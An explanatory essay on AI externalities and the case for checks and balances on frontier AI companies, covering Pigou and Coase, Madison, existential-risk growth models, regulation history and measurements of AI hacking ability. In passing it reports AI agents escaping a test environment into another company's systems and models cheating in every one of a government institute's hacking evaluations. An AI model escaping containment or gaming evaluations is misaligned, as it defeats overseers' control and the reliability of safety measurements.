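# Externalities from advanced AI and the case for checks and balances on the companies that build it

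## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose the activity and who neither pay nor are paid for its effects on them. Economists have used the idea for about a century to explain why factories pollute and why basic research is underfunded. More recently, some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence have applied it to themselves. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The argument is that if the worst harms from those models would fall mostly on outsiders, the developers should not be the only judges of whether their work is safe enough.

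Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, stated the conclusion in its broadest form in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wrote that both need checks and balances. He cited the East India Company and the American firms of the Gilded Age as companies that grew strong enough to capture a state or behave like one. His remedies include regulation by law and more separation of powers inside AI companies than private firms usually have.

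Anthropic had made a similar argument on narrower grounds three years earlier, in a 2023 post introducing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. It justified the Trust on economic grounds, arguing that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well the larger a company's externalities are. AI's externalities, it said, might be "unprecedentedly large", including national security risks, threats to humanity as a whole, and enormous benefits to health. Anthropic saw no conflict between profit and public benefit in most daily decisions, and wanted the Trust for extreme events.

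Two worries about companies that build advanced AI are easily confused. A company might become powerful enough to escape state control, or it might impose a risk on strangers simply by selling a product. The economics of externalities applies to the second worry.

### Externalities: Pigou and Coase

A factory that burns coal is the standard example of an externality. The owner pays for coal and labour, and the customers pay for the goods, but the smoke also harms the neighbours, who are not compensated. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou counted the damage to buildings and vegetables, the extra washing and cleaning, and the artificial light that people need under a dirty sky. His definition, which is still useful, covers cases where one person provides a paid service to another and in doing so also helps or harms third parties, but nobody can practicably collect payment from those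 who gain or enforce compensation for those who lose.

Pigou compared the marginal private net product, which is what the investor gains from one more unit of investment, with the marginal social net product, which is what everybody together gains from it. Suppose that another £100 spent on a factory brings its owner £8 a year and costs the neighbours £5 in soot, so that the social gain is £3. If the same £100 would have earned £6 in a clean trade, the country would be better off with the clean trade. But the owner, without being malicious or stupid, compares £8 with £6 and puts the money into the factory. A tax of £5 a year would reduce the owner's gain from the factory to £3 and make the clean trade the better choice.

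Pigou, who founded the tax approach to externalities, thought taxes and subsidies were the most obvious remedies, but not always sufficient ones. When many people's actions affect one another in highly complex ways, he wrote, government may also need "authoritative control". His example was town planning. No set of charges on individual builders would produce a well-planned town, so some authority had to be able to limit how high and how densely they built, and so to refuse permission.

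Externalities can also be good. Pigou considered scientific research the most important example, because inventors capture only part of what their discoveries are worth. A developer whose model speeds up medicine may be doing too little of that work from society's point of view, while taking too much risk. Pigou also discussed a railway that takes business from a canal. The canal's owners lose, but shippers gain at least as much from the lower charges, and he called it a fallacy to count the owners' loss as a social cost of the railway. Economists now call effects that occur only through prices pecuniary externalities, and do not treat them as market failures by themselves. Anthropic's list of externalities includes "large-scale economic disruption", some of which may turn out to be pecuniary.

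Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, attacked the conclusions that economists had drawn from Pigou's book. He pointed out that protecting one party from harm also harms the other. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door and a court silences it, the confectioner suffers instead. The question is therefore which harm is more serious. Coase argued that if the two can bargain cheaply, they will work this out themselves, whichever of them the law favours.

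Coase used the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer destroys $3 worth. Suppose (the figure is not Coase's) that it would earn the rancher $2. If the rancher is liable for damage, he will not pay $3 to earn $2, so he stops at two steers. If he is not liable, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to do without the third steer. Both are then 50 cents better off, and the herd still stops at two. If the third steer earned $4, the rancher would keep it under either rule. The liability rule affects who ends up richer but not the number of cattle.

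All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A rancher and a farmer can manage that, but smoke over a city affects too many people, and in such cases Coase thought government regulation could well do better than the market. He also described regulators as fallible, open to political pressure and free of competition, and believed that economists had tended to overrate what regulation achieves. He insisted that doing nothing should also be considered, for cases where every remedy costs more than the harm.

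AI resembles the cattle case for a business that buys access to a model, because the business can negotiate terms, and the smoke case for the general public. Anthropic drew the same distinction, saying that customers, workers and suppliers can often demand a price that reflects what a deal costs them, while the public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it. People who might suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that a model helped to produce are even less able to bargain than Pigou's neighbours, because they do not know who they are until it happens. They cannot use Coase's solution, but his warning about the cost of the alternatives still applies.

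### Checks and balances

The other half of the argument comes from constitutional theory. A check here means a person or body, other than the one deciding, that can see and challenge a decision. A full check can also stop it. The classic account is *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. In it, James Madison observed that writing down limits on power is not enough to enforce them. His solution was to divide power among departments of government and give the people in each one both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and the defence had to be in proportion to the danger of attack.

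Much of the essay is practical advice on keeping the departments of government independent of one another. The members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should depend on them as little as possible for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature can cut is not really independent. Madison allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, since the job requires rare qualifications. He relied on permanent tenure to make up for it, because judges who cannot lose their positions soon stop feeling grateful to whoever chose them. Anyone who has to find inspectors for a field with few experts faces the same trade-off between expertise and independence.

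The design rests on an older rule that nobody should be judge in his own cause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about who controls frontier AI, cites Dr Bonham's Case, decided in England in 1610, as the rule's legal source. Madison gave the reason for the rule in *The Federalist 10* (1787), writing that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Bias and corruption are separate failings, and bias does not require dishonesty. A developer's staff may sincerely believe that a model is safe and still have reached that belief more easily because the company needs it to be true.

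Madison applied the rule to legislators as well as individuals. He observed that legislators who vote on debts are creditors or debtors themselves, and so are parties to the causes they decide. Handing the decision to a government is therefore not enough to satisfy the rule. It also applies to Amodei, who is a party to any question about regulating AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest laboratories absorb most easily, so a large developer that asks for oversight may gain some advantage over its smaller rivals. This is a reason to examine the argument on its merits, whoever makes it.

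### Companies are not states

Madison thought the method applied outside government too. In the later essay, he wrote that the policy of setting rival interests against each other runs through human affairs, "private as well as public". Companies already use it on a small scale, as when one employee enters a payment and another must approve it. Coase, who called government "a super-firm", gives a different reason to compare companies with governments. Inside a firm, the people at the top allocate resources by administrative decision rather than by bargaining, much as a government does.

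He then explained how a firm differs from a government. A firm has competitors who may do the same work at lower cost, and it has to buy labour and materials from people who can refuse. A government can conscript people, seize property and send the police. Companies are also subject to courts, and their customers can leave. The American framers were dividing a sovereign power with nothing above it, whereas an AI company already faces several checks, so anyone who wants to add more has to show what the existing ones miss.

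The harm that customers, competitors and courts fail to prevent is mostly harm to third parties. Customers leave over a bad product or a high price, but they have much less reason to leave over a danger to somebody else. A competitor may punish a company's caution, rather than its carelessness, by releasing first. Courts can stop a harmful activity as well as award damages, as an English court did when a confectioner's noise disturbed a neighbouring doctor. But the court acted only after the doctor complained of a harm that had already begun, and waiting that long works badly when the harm is a catastrophe.

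The comparison with states makes companies look more accountable to the people they affect than they are. Madison regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government, and checks and balances as "auxiliary precautions". A company depends instead on its stockholders, who alone have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out in its 2023 post. Outsiders who would bear the externalities have no vote. A company also has no rival department whose members build their careers on resisting the chief executive, unless someone creates one.

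### The five premises

The economics and the constitutional theory combine into an argument with five premises. Each premise supports some claim on its own, but usually a weaker one than the conclusion.

1. **The possible harm from a technology grows with its power.** This supports more care and more spending on safety, but the developer could be the one to take the care and do the spending. A company that would suffer the whole of any accident has reason enough to try to avoid it.
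2. **Much of the harm would fall on outsiders.** This supports a price, in the form of a tax or a duty to pay damages. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make that case for AI, and they want taxes to work alongside other kinds of oversight, which the revenue could help to fund. Under a price the company keeps the decision. It pays, and goes ahead if the product is worth more to it than the charge.
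3. **The developers' own incentives and promises do not close the gap.** Where there is a harm to prevent, this supports turning voluntary promises into duties that somebody can enforce.
4. **A party with much to gain is a poor sole judge of the risk.** This supports disclosure and a second opinion. The second opinion need not come with a power to overrule the first.
5. **People can build checks that do more good than harm.** Without this premise the other four lead nowhere, because Coase's option of doing nothing wins whenever every available check costs more than it prevents.

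The case for a body that can say no depends on the premises about outsiders, incentives and judgment together, as an invented example shows. A company expects to earn $10 billion by releasing a model, and the public would gain a further $20 billion in benefits that it does not pay for. The release also carries a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $20 trillion. Their expected loss is $40 billion, which exceeds the $30 billion of benefits, so society should want the company to hold back. But the company can lose at most everything it is worth, say $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion, less than the $10 billion it expects to earn.

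A tax of $40 billion would stop the company from releasing the model, but that figure depends on someone estimating the chance of disaster at 1 in 500. If the only people who know the model well enough to make the estimate work for the company, and they put the chance at 1 in 5,000, the tax falls to $4 billion and the release goes ahead. An inspector can add up the laundry bills caused by smoke, but has no such record for a disaster that has not happened. Collecting damages afterwards does not help either, because the company could pay at most a twentieth of them. When the harm is too large to repay and the estimate of its likelihood comes from the party that profits, a price fails and the natural alternative is to require permission. A price may be enough for small, frequent harms that can be measured, such as a data centre's draw on a town's water, which a meter can record.

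The same figures show how much the argument depends on its last premise. If the company is right this time and the true chance is 1 in 5,000, but a nervous overseer insists it is 1 in 500, the overseer blocks a release worth $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $4 billion. An outside judge has no stake in the profits but can still be wrong, and an official who gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for cures is biased too.

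### Four questions for any check

"Oversight" can mean anything from a press release to a power of veto, so the last premise requires a way to tell one arrangement from another. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which exists only when identifiable people have "the information, authority, independence and time required" to decide that it should stop. This distinction can be adapted to the remedies proposed for AI companies by asking four questions about the people who run each check: what they can see, whom they depend on, what they can stop, and whether they act in time.

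The preprint makes an argument but does not test it. It collects fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, and states that these are illustrations, not evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind the paper recommends. The four conditions are still useful because each one corresponds to a way real overseers have failed.

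Checks on an AI company are limited by the information overseers can get. An outsider who reads a company's published safety report learns only what the company chose to publish, while one with an employee's access can also look at the failed tests. Even then, the overseer may need the company's own experts to explain what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their proposals would reduce this dependence but not remove it.

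An overseer's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it and who can dismiss it, as Madison advised about judges. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. It approved those accounts and collapsed along with Enron. For software whose failure could kill astronauts, NASA uses a checking team with its own engineers, managers and budget, because it considers none of these sufficient alone.

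On the power to stop, Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count a power to warn, audit, publish or recommend as control. That is too strict if it means such powers are worthless. In Sweden, a council of senior judges gives an opinion on bills before parliament votes. It cannot block a bill, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so in public. A formal power to stop can also go unused. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, yet it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Madison feared that an absolute veto might not be used firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. He looked for a way to give the weaker branch allies instead of a bare power to refuse.

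Older institutions could count on having time more often than on any other condition. A ship in quarantine waited outside the harbour until somebody had checked it, and a stock exchange halts trading at a level it set in advance, while markets were calm. AI development has few such pauses. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a United Nations scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The engineers had full access to the company's systems and still took about two months to recognise the problem.

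## Whether the harms of powerful technology grow over time

The premise that a technology's possible harm grows with its power can mean three things. The worst event people could cause with it may get larger, the probability of a catastrophe in any given year may rise, or the total harm to the average person may rise. These can move in opposite directions, as they did in aviation, though writers often treat them as one claim. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, and a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife killed 583 in 1977, largely because jumbo jets hold so many more passengers. Yet over the same decades, flying became much safer for each passenger.

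The claim about average harm is the hardest to defend. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to more than 70 today, even though people invented nuclear weapons and cars became common during that time. If technology has been making the average person worse off, the effect does not show up in how long people live. But life expectancy cannot settle the other two claims, because it does not reflect the risk of catastrophes that have not happened.

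### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the best-known case that both the worst event and its yearly probability have grown. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he argued that a civilisation that can reshape its planet can also destroy itself. He thought only some civilisations would learn restraint and survive this "time of perils".

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit explained why the size of the worst event matters. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction also prevents every later generation.

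In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He put the chance of one caused by AI at about 1 in 10, higher than for any other cause.

Spread evenly over time, Ord's figure is a hazard rate of about 1 in 550 a year. The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids contribute less than 1 in 870,000 a year. If both figures are right, human activity has raised the yearly risk to more than a thousand times its natural level. The natural estimate is more solid because it rests on a very long record of disasters and of how long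 other mammal species survive, while Ord's is one careful person's judgment. It is easier to accept that the risk has risen than that it has risen this much, since before 1945 nobody had a weapon that could threaten most of humanity.

If Ord's 1-in-6 chance of catastrophe applied to every century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Anyone who accepts his estimate and still hopes for a long future must therefore believe that the danger will pass. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose criticism Trammell and Aschenbrenner address, complained that people had mostly asserted this without defending it.

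### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to rise as invention continues. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

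Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large and expensive industry can make. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have released the energy of the atom by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban glass, metal and electricity, and among billions of people some would want to destroy a city. It was luck that bombs turned out to be hard to make, since no scientist or government arranged it.

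The risk from a weapon depends heavily on how many groups have access to it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten states have a weapon and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.1 percent. If ten thousand groups have the same weapon and the same chance of using it, the yearly chance rises to about 63 percent. That is several hundred times higher, even though the weapon is no more powerful and its owners are no more malicious.

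Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". He meant a world where states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varied motives. He did not claim to have proved the hypothesis. His example of easy nuclear weapons shows that such a destructive technology is conceivable, but not how many there are or whether other inventions would arrive in time to protect against them. Economists have tried to model whether that protection would come in time.

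### How wealth can buy safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divided an economy's output into consumption, C, which brings risk with it, and safety output, H, which reduces risk. Safety output includes such things as laboratory protection and more reliable locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard rate in his model is:

hazard rate = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β measures how strongly safety output lowers it. C and H are world totals, not amounts per person, because the climate responds to total emissions and the danger from an escaped virus does not depend on how many people shared the laboratory.

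Suppose the economy doubles and people keep spending the same share of it on safety, so that C and H both double. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2^(ε−β). If ε is 1, the hazard rate rises by about 41 percent when β is 0.5 and falls by about 29 percent when β is 1.5. There is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to estimate ε and β.

The share can change, however. As people get richer, they gain less from another unit of consumption and value staying alive more. In one simple version of Aschenbrenner's equations, a year of life is worth one year's consumption to someone who consumes 2 units, three years' to someone who consumes 4, and seven years' to someone who consumes 8. Rich societies therefore move workers and scientists into safety, even if their members are impatient and care only about themselves. If ε is moderately larger than β, the hazard rate first rises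 with growth and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have described pollution in the same way. If ε is much larger than β and the difficulty of making new discoveries rises very quickly, no amount of spending prevents an eventual catastrophe.

The hazard rate also has to fall fast enough. At a constant 1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five. If the rate starts at 1 percent and halves every twenty years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 75 percent.

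Growth and safety can also compete. In an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in that model uses inventors who could be working on safety, though it is not bad in itself. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner similarly find that, for AI, a planner who weighs everyone's welfare would give up a good deal of consumption to avoid even a small risk of extinction.

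### Why slower is not always safer

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the model around two kinds of risk. State risk comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an experiment with a dangerous virus or the first run of an AI system whose effects nobody knows.

The speed of development affects different kinds of risk differently. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a state risk, one that lasts as long as the stage does, of 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through is about 61 percent if the stage lasts fifty years, and about 78 percent if development goes twice as fast and the stage lasts twenty-five. Stopping halfway is the worst choice, because the danger then continues indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what would happen if some shock returned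 the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Faster development raises the total transition risk only if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. It could do so if people run experiments side by side and learn less from one before starting the next. Otherwise, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same.

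Existing technology and new experiments both pose risks, so the best speed of development lies between the slowest and the fastest. In the invented example below, the world needs 100 steps of development to reach safety. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year. New experiments add 0.025 percent a year at a speed of one step a year, and this added risk quadruples each time the speed doubles.

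| Steps per year | Years in danger | Risk per year | Accumulated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.106% | 21% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.7% | 21% |

In this example, two steps a year is the safest speed. The safest speed would be lower if existing technology were less dangerous, but it would be zero only if existing technology posed no risk. This is the central result of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

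Good policy strengthens the result. In the 2024 version, society can lower the hazard rate by giving up some potential consumption. Suppose doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving the share of potential output that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. After technology doubles, society could keep consumption at its old level and face half the original hazard, or keep the hazard constant and consume 41 percent more. A richer society can choose some of both, and it has more to lose from a catastrophe.

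The result concerns the growth of technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of everything. They also give a case where safety measures improve on their own timetable and dangerous technology speeds up without them. The accumulated risk can then go from finite to infinite, which makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. Whether AI resembles that case depends on whether safety research, testing and law can speed up along with the models.

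The larger difficulty is that the model assumes a planner who weighs the danger to everyone against the gains to everyone and chooses accordingly. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter objected that fear of a rival can drive a country to build dangerous weapons however rich it is. Similarly, if a company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, its customers' growing wealth does not by itself give it a reason to protect strangers.

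Applied to AI companies, the growth models support spending on safety much more clearly than they support a general slowdown. More safety output lowers the hazard rate whatever the values of ε and β, while a general slowdown helps only under particular conditions and can do harm. Holding back one dangerous AI model is different from a general slowdown and is consistent with the growth models, but its defenders have to show that the particular delay lowers the risk.

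### Cars, aircraft and medicines

Several dangerous technologies became much safer after governments set up institutions to oversee them, but it is harder to establish whether the institutions caused the improvement.

About 51,000 people died on American roads in 1966, the year Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The death rate that year was about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven, and by 2019 it had fallen 80 percent, to about 1.1. But it had already fallen by more than three-quarters before the law, from about 24 in 1921. In both periods it fell by about 3 percent a year. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better hospitals had been saving lives for decades, so simply comparing the rates before and after the law would overstate the regulator's effect.

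Individual safety devices provide better evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which grew out of the 1966 law, estimates that a seat belt with a shoulder strap cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of death by about 45 percent. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians, which would have moved the harm from the car's occupants to outsiders. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found little sign of this effect after American states made seat belts compulsory. The regulator probably saved many lives, although fewer than the whole decline suggests.

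Whether the harm from cars grew over time also depends on how it is measured. Annual US road deaths rose from about 4 per 100,000 people in 1913 to about 29 in 1937, even though deaths per mile fell, because people drove so much more. A technology can therefore do more total harm as its use spreads, even while it becomes safer. By 2019, US road deaths had fallen to about 11 per 100,000 people.

The Grand Canyon collision led Congress to create a federal aviation agency in 1958, with control over both civil and military air traffic. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engines, radar and flight simulators also improved over those years, and airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes, which destroy aircraft and frighten away customers. Even so, the risk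 was more than thirty times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft. Training, maintenance and supervision seem to account for much of that gap.

The history of medicines comes closer to an experiment, because the sedative thalidomide reached two rich countries, West Germany and the United States, in the same years, but only the United States had an official who could refuse permission to sell it. In 1937 an American company had dissolved a new drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A 1938 law then required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey,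 kept asking for better evidence. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide, thousands of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly because the company had given doctors samples or mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

The same agency later approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin. American deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017. The power to refuse approval worked when the reviewer had doubts, but it did not help when the agency misjudged how people would use a drug.

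These records support the view that institutions can reduce harm, but those institutions learned from accidents. Investigators could study one crash and prevent the next. An existential catastrophe would leave no such opportunity, and even a smaller AI disaster might do too much harm to be justified by what we learned from it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In each of these cases the law came after the deaths. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this happens so often. When a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, workers have learned trades and customers have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. By 1966, for example, Americans had built suburbs where people needed a car. The government could still require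 seat belts, but reducing the number of cars had become much harder.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions they could correct later, watch for signs of error, and avoid depending on one technology so heavily that they could not give it up. For AI, this advice favours modest early measures, such as testing and disclosure, over detailed rules about harms that nobody yet understands. It also makes irreversible steps a special concern, such as publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot get back copies that others have downloaded.

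The dilemma of when to regulate is worse when a technology develops quickly. Lawmakers had about seventy years between the first American road death and the federal vehicle safety law. If a dangerous capability can appear between one AI model and the next, they may have only a few months between when it is too early to act and when it is too late.

### How fast AI's dangerous capabilities are growing

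The best measurements concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models on a set of hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, traced how this length had grown. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by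 the firm Lyptus Research, which put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024.

These figures have errors in both directions. AISI limited how much computing each model could use per task, so the figures understate what the models can do. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In July 2026 it also reported finding models that cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations, so a pass may not always reflect the skill the task was meant to measure.

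In December 2026 the institute announced results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the model's fastest run. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

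The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. An important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

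These results are strong evidence that a single attacker could do more damage than before. They are weaker evidence about the yearly probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on who has the models, what those people want and how well others defend themselves. Bostrom's point about access matters more here than the models' peak skill. Almost anyone can afford an attack that costs $168 in computing, and the skill soon spreads beyond the companies that develop it. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so the hazard rate could rise or fall as access spreads.

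### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as independent agents. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan has since said that he does not expect this to change even with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

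Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company. In May 2026 they explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their view of misuse rests on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They conceded that AI might upset that balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They propose resilience, meaning better defences throughout society that work wherever an attack comes from. For hacking, this includes paying people to find weaknesses and testing hospitals' systems as thoroughly as technology companies' systems. For engineered diseases, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA.

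Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security. The internet made it possible for a destructive program to spread by itself from machine to machine, and a fifteen-year-old could bring down major websites. People responded with safer software and faster repairs, and governments did not restrict access to computers. When automated tools became better than any human at finding certain software flaws, their makers published the tools, which helped defenders more than attackers. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. The government later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which anarchists used in so many attacks that the public accepted much wider police surveillance.

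The encryption case shows that officials can be wrong about a danger. The case of the automated tools is less reassuring than it looks, because people still had to turn a flaw into an attack, whereas models did the whole job themselves in the Zero Energy test. In other work, the two scientists point out that AI agents are less reliable than their accuracy scores suggest, and the Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which they and their colleagues propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Unreliability limits what a hospital or a bank can safely hand over to AI, but it protects much less well against hackers, who can keep trying after repeated failures.

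Critics question whether slow effects make AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions. The journalist Derek Thompson admires Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay and agrees with much of its economics, but asks what follows if it is wrong about the danger. He observes that AI models gain abilities their developers did not plan or predict, and thinks this could justify a government ban on companies selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such a ban would burden companies for what criminals do, and would soon fail because open-weight models are only months behind. They also want anyone who proposes restrictions to say where those restrictions would stop.

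Thompson's question matters because a government could do more harm by wrongly treating AI as normal than by wrongly treating it as exceptional. The second mistake would slow progress and give officials too much power, but the loss from the first may be permanent. This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is bad enough, though, so it requires some evidence that the restriction would work.

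The two sides partly agree on outside checks. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers among the measures that both camps accept. They consider testing before release a mild intervention that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, but they oppose requiring companies to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The few months before a new ability becomes freely available do little to keep it from criminals permanently, but they give a hospital enough time to repair its systems, provided that somebody outside the company has learned what the new model can do.

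## Which costs of advanced AI fall on outsiders

A hospital that has to repair its computers because a new AI model has made hacking cheaper bears a cost from a product it may never have used. The argument's second premise, that much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on outsiders, depends on how many of AI's harms are like this one. Some are different, because customers accept certain risks when they buy a product, and some losses to one person are matched by gains to another.

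### Who bears each kind of harm

A law firm whose AI model invents court cases loses money and reputation, but it can demand a refund, switch to a rival or pay less next time. The price of the product therefore reflects at least part of the harm to paying customers. This works only if buyers can judge what they are getting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) points out that the first AI products to become popular had output that a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Checking gets harder as AI takes on longer tasks, and buyers cannot bargain over faults they do not see. The harm may also fall on someone who had no part in the sale, such as a patient whose hospital bought a diagnostic tool that missed her tumour.

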